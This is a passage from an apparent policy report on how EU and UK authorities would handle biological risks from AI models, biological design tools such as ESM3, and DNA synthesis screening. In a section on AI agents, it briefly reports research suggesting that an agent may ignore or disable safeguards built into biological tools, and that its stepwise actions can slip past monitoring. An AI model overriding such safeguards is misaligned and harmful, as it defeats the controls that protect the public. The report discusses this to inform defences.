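The argument against treating an AI model as a threat under the regulation is stronger. The regulation defines a threat as a serious health hazard of biological, chemical, environmental or unknown origin, with a significant risk of spreading between countries. Software can help someone create such a hazard, but it is not itself a hazard of biological origin. An official who tried to send an alert about a model would also have nothing to enter for the agent, the place of the incident or the means of transmission, and the national health authorities that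 received the alert would have no patients to isolate or samples to test.

The answer would probably change if police found a dangerous virus in a flat and conversations with an AI model on the suspect's computer. Nobody would be ill, but there would be an actual virus that might already have infected someone. Health authorities could reasonably send an alert about the virus and mention the model as part of the virus's origin.

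The regulation also lets a government or the Commission ask for coordination on other kinds of threat in exceptional emergencies. This route is poorly suited to a threat from an AI model, because it requires that earlier public health measures have proved insufficient, and before an outbreak there would normally have been none.

The Health Security Committee can still discuss a model without an alert, because its tasks include preparedness planning. The Commission or any member state can ask it to meet, so a worried health ministry has a way to raise the subject. If the committee decides a matter is outside its remit, it can recommend sending it to a body responsible under another EU law, which could be the AI Office. But a committee of 27 members is slow, and a developer would be reluctant to let all of them hear about an unreleased product.

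### What the AI Office may tell each body

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, other confidential business information and public security. It does not stop the Commission from exchanging information or issuing warnings where it has a right or duty to do so. The Act does not mention HERA or ECDC in this context, so the difference between them comes mainly from their legal status.

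HERA is the easier partner for the AI Office to share test results with, because the information stays inside the Commission, whose staff all have a duty of professional secrecy. HERA also negotiates contracts with drug companies, so it is used to handling commercial secrets. The AI Office should still share only what HERA needs.

ECDC is a separate legal body, and representatives of national governments sit on its management board. Its staff have a duty of secrecy too, but the AI Office would need a better reason to send it a developer's confidential documents. The AI Office could often avoid sending them, because ECDC does not need to know a model's name or how the developer tested it to say how quickly hospitals would notice a certain kind of infection. A short warning that named only the family of viruses would reveal few commercial secrets, though it might be sensitive for security reasons.

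### What connects them so far

The main legal documents on HERA and ECDC, a 2021 decision and a 2022 regulation, establish no formal link with the AI Office, but both predate it. The Commission's 2025 review is slightly better evidence, because it describes HERA's dealings with foreign governments and with departments for health, research, civil protection and industry, and never mentions the AI Office. But it covers only the period to November 2024, when the office was less than a year old.

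HERA's *Annual work plan 2025* (2025) promised to gather intelligence on threats in cooperation with other Commission services and ECDC's surveillance system. The phrase "other Commission services" is too general to show whether the AI Office is included. None of these documents describes an agreement, a joint exercise or a shared project with the AI Office. A later work programme or unpublished arrangements could still include one, and two Commission departments can cooperate without a formal agreement.

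HERA and ECDC needed a formal agreement even with each other, and in 2023 they signed working arrangements to improve their cooperation. Respondents to the Commission's later review still complained of duplication and unclear roles. A similar agreement with the AI Office could be short, but it would need to name a contact in each body, state what kind of result the office should report, and set a deadline for a reply.

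Even without one, the Commission could use existing meetings. HERA's board, where every member state has a seat and ECDC may observe, meets at least four times a year, and the Commission can invite outside experts. A smaller committee of commissioners gives HERA political direction. Under the 2021 decision, its members are a vice-president for health and the commissioners responsible for health, the internal market, research and crisis management. In 2021 the internal market commissioner also oversaw digital policy, which is now a separate portfolio held by Henna Virkkunen. She is responsible for the AI Office but, as the decision is worded, has no automatic seat on the committee. HERA also runs regular crisis exercises, and could start one with a test result instead of a sick patient.

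### The comparison with cyber security

ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, has a much clearer role in dealing with advanced AI. Under the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), it will help the Commission write guidance on how developers can give trusted European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. With the Joint Research Centre, it will build a secure platform where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can try such models. The guidance and the platform were both due by the end of 2026. ENISA will also publish advice on AI-powered attacks and help organise repairs to widely used open-source software.

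The plan mentions biology only briefly. A footnote gives it as an example of another field where misuse of increasingly capable models could endanger public health. The Commission also wants to establish a European model-evaluation capacity in 2027, and expects it to provide early warnings about biotechnology as well as cyber security. But cyber security is the only field the plan requires it to cover, and the plan does not name HERA or ECDC.

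These omissions do not show that the Commission is neglecting biology, since a plan about cyber security will naturally concentrate on the cyber agency. There is also some case for addressing cyber security first. Criminals already use AI to attack computer networks, and specialists can safely test a model against a copy of a network but have no equivalent way to rehearse a real epidemic.

Still, most of ENISA's tasks have an obvious biological equivalent. Vaccine researchers may need model capabilities that developers block for the public, and HERA could help decide who qualifies for access because it knows many of the companies and institutes that do this work. The action plan also calls for preparations in case a company or foreign government withdraws access to a model, and a European vaccine project that relied on an American model would face the same risk. The easiest improvement would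 be to require the new evaluation capacity to cover biology and to ask HERA and ECDC which results they want to receive.

### The hypothetical case in the EU

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case lets AISI tell the AI Office about its result on beginners and viruses three weeks before the release.

The AI Office could demand the full results and ask its CBRN contractors whether the tests were sound. HERA has a catalogue of countermeasures for its priority threats, so it could probably say within days whether Europe has vaccines or treatments for the viruses concerned. ECDC could estimate how soon doctors would recognise the first cases and how far the infection might have spread by then.

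Their answers could change the decision. If Europe had a large stock of an effective vaccine, the office might accept stricter account checks and let the release go ahead. If there were no treatment and the first cases would look like ordinary influenza, the office would have a much better reason to order a delay. But the AI Act does not require the office to consult either body, and it could easily decide without them.

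Three weeks is enough for some practical preparation. ECDC could ask reference laboratories whether their tests would detect the viruses, and HERA could find out which diagnostic products were in short supply. Neither could produce a new vaccine. There would be no grounds for an alert, so national health ministries would learn about the problem only if the Commission told them, perhaps through the Health Security Committee.

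If the release went ahead and someone used the model to start an outbreak, the health alert system would work as usual once doctors noticed the cases. ECDC would assess the disease, governments would coordinate their response, and Europol would help if there were signs of a crime. But they might not know about the test result. AI Office staff have no obvious reason to follow health alerts, so they might not notice that the disease resembled the one in AISI's tests. If the office had told even one person at HERA about the result before the release, that person could make the connection.

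### Health cooperation with Britain

Britain no longer has routine access to the EU's health alert system. Under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, the main treaty between Britain and the EU since Brexit, each side must inform the other of a serious cross-border health threat that affects it. The EU can give Britain temporary access to the alert system during a particular threat if Britain asks in writing, and can invite it to the Health Security Committee, but it does not have to do either. The treaty defines a health threat in much the same way as EU law, so a dangerous AI model would again be hard to count as one without an outbreak.

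The treaty also provides for scientific cooperation between ECDC and its British counterpart, UKHSA. In December 2021 the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding that gives their scientists a regular way to discuss outbreaks and share expertise. At their London summit in May 2025, Britain and the EU agreed a security and defence partnership that includes health security as a subject for closer cooperation. The partnership is a political commitment and gives neither side a right to the other's test results. The UK government reported in July 2026 that it had also signed memorandums with the United States and Japan on advanced life sciences research and biological threats.

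A warning from AISI could therefore reach ECDC through the AI Office or through UKHSA, which already has a relationship with ECDC. A developer might prefer the UKHSA route because neither health agency can fine it. But there is no public evidence that AISI sends such warnings to UKHSA, and if one did reach ECDC this way, ECDC would have to decide whether to inform the AI Office.

Sending information from the EU to Britain would be even harder. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries if a suitable confidentiality agreement is in place. AISI is not a regulator, and UKHSA does not regulate AI, so neither fits this provision well. The AI Office would probably need the developer's consent to send either of them a full test result, though it could give a general warning about the kind of virus involved.

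## Specialised biological models and synthetic DNA

AISI and the AI Office work mainly on general AI models, which people use by typing in ordinary language. Biologists also use specialised models that cannot hold a conversation. Some design proteins, and others predict what a change in a gene will do. It is much less clear which laws apply to these models and who should test them. Their designs remain computer files until someone makes the DNA, so companies that sell synthetic DNA have a chance to stop a dangerous project.

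### How biological models differ from chatbots

ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a typical example. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 to fill in missing parts of proteins' sequences, shapes and functions. A scientist can enter part of a sequence, or keywords for a function, and the model proposes the rest. Scientists have used it to design a new fluorescent protein, which they then made in a laboratory to check that it worked.

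ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, according to Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. EvolutionaryScale offers the other two only through an online service with safety filters. Many biological models are more open than ESM3. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, gives Evo 2, AlphaFold and OpenFold 3 as examples of public releases.

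Specialised biological models are hard to operate, so most users are trained scientists. Hopkins, who works on health security policy at Johns Hopkins University, argues that chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, while biological models could also make an attack far more destructive. But Peppin and others, in a 2025 paper cited by Qureshi and colleagues, thought current biological tools were unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

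Tests designed for chatbots are poorly suited to specialised biological models. AISI's question sets cannot be used on a model that does not take written questions, and a trial with beginners would show little because most of them would never get the model to run. It would be better to give trained scientists either the new model or the best older tools, and compare how many of their designs work. But few scientists have the right skills, and someone would have to make the designs in a laboratory. Virologists can rarely tell from a new protein's sequence whether it will work as intended, although they can often spot a mistake in written advice.

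A chatbot can refuse a request if the user's words reveal a harmful purpose, but a biological model receives a sequence with no explanation, and a vaccine designer and an attacker might enter the same one. Hopkins suggested in a talk, *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models*, that controls might therefore have to come earlier in a biological model's life than in a language model's.

### AI agents that operate biological models

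The skill needed to run biological models has limited who can misuse them. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (31 July 2026), the Frontier Model Forum explains how AI agents could remove much of that obstacle. Agents can help users choose the right tool, format data, write short programs and interpret technical results, which users normally have to do themselves.

Suppose a chemist who cannot program wants an enzyme that survives in hot water. An AI agent could pick a protein model, put the request in a form the model accepts, and run the model. It could then pass the candidates to a second model that predicts stability, and explain in plain English which look best. The chemist would still have to make the enzyme and test it.

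The Forum sees two risks. Agents could let people with little training use advanced biological tools, and they could help experts combine tools to produce designs that would otherwise be impractical. The evidence for the first risk is stronger, though still early. The Forum cites a RAND assessment from June 2026, which found that agents can already do the initial work of selecting and operating several biological tools. The Forum expects agents to manage longer projects "in the near future", but reports no measurements of its own.

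The Forum recommends that developers test general models and biological models together, because a general model may look harmless when tested without biological tools, and a biological model tested alone may look too difficult for most people to use. The recommendation is somewhat more credible because the Forum represents the large AI developers, who would have to pay for many of the tests.

It also reports RAND experiments suggesting that safeguards built into a single biological tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. The Forum concludes that controls are needed on general models, biological tools and the computer systems that connect them. Monitoring also has to change, because each step an agent takes can look harmless even when the whole sequence looks suspicious.

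Keeping a biological model private may not protect it for long. In October 2026, AISI began testing whether coding agents can rebuild such models from published papers. If they can, an attacker would not need the original.

### Whether the AI Act covers biological models

The AI Act's duties to test for biological risk and reduce it apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a model that is not general-purpose is exempt, however dangerous it is. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can form part of many other systems. The protein model ESM3 clearly meets the last condition. The Act does not specify whether many different tasks within protein science count as a wide range.

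The Act's recitals give conflicting guidance on whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Recital 98 suggests that a model is general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which includes learning to fill in hidden parts of the data. Even the smallest ESM3 model fits that description. But recital 99's examples are models that handle text, audio, images or video, and ESM3 is very different from these.

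The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are narrower. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same test. An earlier draft proposed 10^22 operations and the ability to generate text or images, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Its examples of models outside the definition include one that plays chess and one that models weather or physical systems.

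These are the results for the smallest and largest versions of ESM3:

| Test | 1.4 billion parameters | 98 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At least a billion parameters (recital 98) | Yes | Yes |
| More than 10^23 operations (guidelines) | Probably not | Yes, about 10^24 |
| Generates human language, or images or video from text (guidelines) | No | No |
| More than 10^25 operations (presumption of systemic risk) | No | No |

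Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest model, but this is probably the figure for the largest. The smallest model has 1.4 billion parameters and would need about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for one pass through the 771 billion tokens they report, by the usual estimate from parameters and tokens. It would need about 165 passes to reach their figure, while the largest would need two or three. Hopkins also gives about 10^24 operations for the largest model.

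The correction matters because the small model is the one people can run without EvolutionaryScale's filters. That model appears to meet neither the Commission's computation criterion nor its language criterion.

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. Hopkins agrees that the guidelines appear to exclude such models, but argues that the AI Office could read them differently. The guidelines refer to language without specifying human language, and ESM3 reads and writes protein sequences, in which order carries meaning much as it does in a sentence. The guidelines also allow for a model that fails the usual test but "exceptionally" displays significant generality. Hopkins thinks ESM3 could qualify because it stores a great deal of knowledge about proteins and reasons across their sequence, structure and function.

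The argument about language is clever but strained. The Commission's reasons for choosing language describe what people do with English or French, and its reference to speech also suggests that it meant human language. The exception for unusual generality is a more promising basis for covering ESM3, especially since recital 98 supports it, and it could cover the small model too. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. As the text stands, though, a developer could reasonably conclude that the Act does not cover ESM3.

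Winning that argument would achieve little by itself, because providers of ordinary general-purpose models only have duties to document them and share information. To require biological testing, the Commission would also have to designate ESM3 as posing a systemic risk. The Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input or output. Both papers treat this as a sign that lawmakers had biological risk in mind, though it could equally refer to a chatbot that also reads DNA. The Commission would still need to show that a protein model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced general models.

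The evidence of danger is also not very firm. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven stages of a biological attack easier, but they based this on its documentation and did no experiments. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Hopkins says this exemption does not cover ESM3-large, which has commercial uses, but it might cover a university's model.

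Qureshi and colleagues suggest designating ESM3 under the existing Act, revising the guidelines, amending the Act, or using other laws such as export controls. They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy but also want revised guidelines. The guidelines seem the better place to start, because the Commission can change them on its own and developers would know the rule in advance. A revised test should depend on what a model can do, so that it does not burden the many biological tools that pose little risk.

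Under the EU AI Act, a company whose general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk must assess biological risk, and it could hardly do so properly without considering the tools its customers will connect to the model. The Act can therefore apply to an AI agent that operates ESM3 even if it does not apply to ESM3 itself. It would not affect an expert who runs ESM3 directly.

### Britain's response

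*How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, part of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's early advice to the British government, recommended that AISI and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, support work on safeguards. It also recommended that DSIT write initially voluntary guidelines for developers. Smith, Rose and colleagues did not propose regulation, because they thought nobody yet understood the risks or the remedies well enough to decide which models a law should cover.

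Research on safeguards has progressed the most. In 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for a scientist to find out whether access controls, monitoring or limits built into biological models can reliably prevent dangerous uses. The recruit will also use published experiments to check whether a model that scores well in computer tests produces designs that work in a laboratory.

AISI's lack of legal powers matters less here because it can download an open biological model and test it without anyone's permission. But it will usually do so after release, when other people also have copies, and it still needs the developer's agreement to test a private model.

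There is less sign of the guidelines for developers. The UK government's July 2026 progress report lists new guidance for organisations that hold large collections of British genomic data, but none for people who build biological models. UKRI's updated statement on research that others could misuse sets out what it expects of the people and organisations it funds. When a university builds a model with public money, the funder may have more influence before release than any regulator.

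### Where a digital design becomes DNA

A design for a gene or protein is a string of letters in a file. To use it, a scientist usually orders the DNA from a company that builds it chemically and sends it by post. Screening means that, before making the DNA, the company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

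Both checks can fail. Software may flag an ordinary order because some genes from dangerous organisms are harmless, and it may miss a new AI design that doesn't resemble anything on the list. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded software can detect some dangerous sequences that AI has reworked, but says companies will need to keep adapting it. Checks on customers often depend on an employee's judgement. An opinion article in The Scientist, *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, calls for standards that an auditor could verify.

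Voluntary screening has a more basic weakness. Even if nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders, a buyer refused by one of them can try the tenth. The suppliers that screen also pay for checks that the tenth avoids.

Britain's screening guidance is voluntary. The UK government has surveyed companies and users to find out how widely they follow it, but its progress report does not give the results. The government aims to decide by July 2027 whether to give the guidance a basis in law. Since DSIT's break-up, it is unclear who will make the decision.

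British and EU officials discussed screening of DNA orders at a technical exchange on engineering biology during the year to July 2026. This is one of their few documented contacts on a practical part of the problem. Similar rules would help both sides, since customers can order DNA from abroad.

Benchtop synthesisers could weaken these controls because they let a laboratory make DNA on its own premises, so no outside supplier sees the order. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argues that national and international rules do not deal with this adequately. It also reports that the White House ordered a revision of the American screening framework in May 2025, then missed its August deadline.

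### The proposed EU Biotech Act

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act*, proposed on 16 December 2025, would make screening compulsory across the EU. Most of it is about helping European biotechnology companies compete, but one part deals with misuse. Suppliers and online marketplaces would have to refuse suspicious orders and report them within 24 hours of judging them suspicious. By comparison, the AI Act's Code of Practice gives an AI developer ten days to report a death.

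Warning signs would include a customer whose identity the supplier cannot confirm, or whose stated purpose does not fit their job. Reports would go to a national contact point with direct links to the police and inspectors. Each country would appoint an inspection authority that could demand records, visit premises and place test orders. Fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which would be €1 million for a supplier with a turnover of €20 million.

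The proposal also covers benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. These machines would not be allowed to store the list of dangerous sequences in a form that users could extract, which is sensible because the list could help an attacker.

Article 52, which addresses biological AI models, would create an Advisory Group on Biosecurity of up to 25 experts in biotechnology, biosecurity, biodefence and AI. If the group suspected that a biological model outside the AI Act posed a systemic risk, it would have to alert the Commission and the member states. If the AI Act did cover the model, the group would inform the Act's scientific panel instead. The Commission therefore seems to accept that some potentially dangerous biological models fall outside the AI Act.

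It is much less clear what would follow an alert. The Commission and member states would have to take "appropriate measures", but Articles 52 and 53 give them no specific power to demand a model, delay its release or fine its developer. Article 53 also cites the wrong paragraph when it mentions the alerts. Lawmakers can easily fix the reference, but they should also decide what the Commission may do after an alert.

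The proposal is still some way from becoming law. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026) record that health ministers agreed a position on an accompanying directive on 16 June 2026. The biosecurity rules are in the separate regulation, on which ministers held only a first debate that day, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The question set for that debate was how to boost health biotechnology, according to the background note, *European Biotech Act I Regulation* (2026). In the European Parliament, the environment committee has given an opinion, but the public health and industry committees lead on the proposal, according to EU Reporter.

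### Who is responsible at each step

| Step | Authority in Britain | Authority in the EU | Main expertise | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a biological model | No power to stop it | AI Office, if the AI Act applies | AISI; the AI Office's contractors | Whether the AI Act applies |
| Use by an AI agent | No power over the developer | AI Office, over a systemic-risk general model | AISI; AI developers | Who is responsible for the combination |
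| DNA order | No general duty to screen | National rules, where they exist | DNA suppliers; pathogen specialists | Whether and when screening becomes compulsory |
| Laboratory work | Home Office for security, Health and Safety Executive for safety | National authorities | Dstl, UKHSA and national laboratories | How inspectors would learn that AI was involved |

The law is strongest at the laboratory stage, where governments regulated dangerous pathogens long before modern AI. The Home Office is also reviewing the security of pathogens and toxins, and plans a project in which specialists act as an attacker. But inspectors mostly visit laboratories they already know about, and by this stage an attacker may have a working design and the DNA to make it.

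DNA orders are therefore the best place for new rules. A supplier can refuse an order without knowing which model produced the design, or whether the AI Act covers that model. Screening also works when the design comes from an open model that nobody can withdraw. It depends on an up-to-date list of dangerous sequences, for which suppliers need advice from pathogen specialists. Articles 46 to 55 of the EU proposal, which cover reporting, inspections and expert advice, give no role to HERA or ECDC. HERA could help with its list of priority threats, and ECDC through its network of reference laboratories.

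Warnings from different steps could also go unconnected. A developer might notice a customer using an agent to run several protein models in an odd combination, and a week later a DNA supplier might refuse an order from the same person. Either event might have an innocent explanation, but together they would justify a closer look. Under the EU proposal, the supplier would report to a contact point linked to the police, while the developer would report to the AI Office, if it reported at all. The contact points should be able to ask AI specialists for help with a suspicious order, and AI developers should know how to reach the contact points. Britain could set up the same arrangement now, before deciding whether to make screening compulsory.
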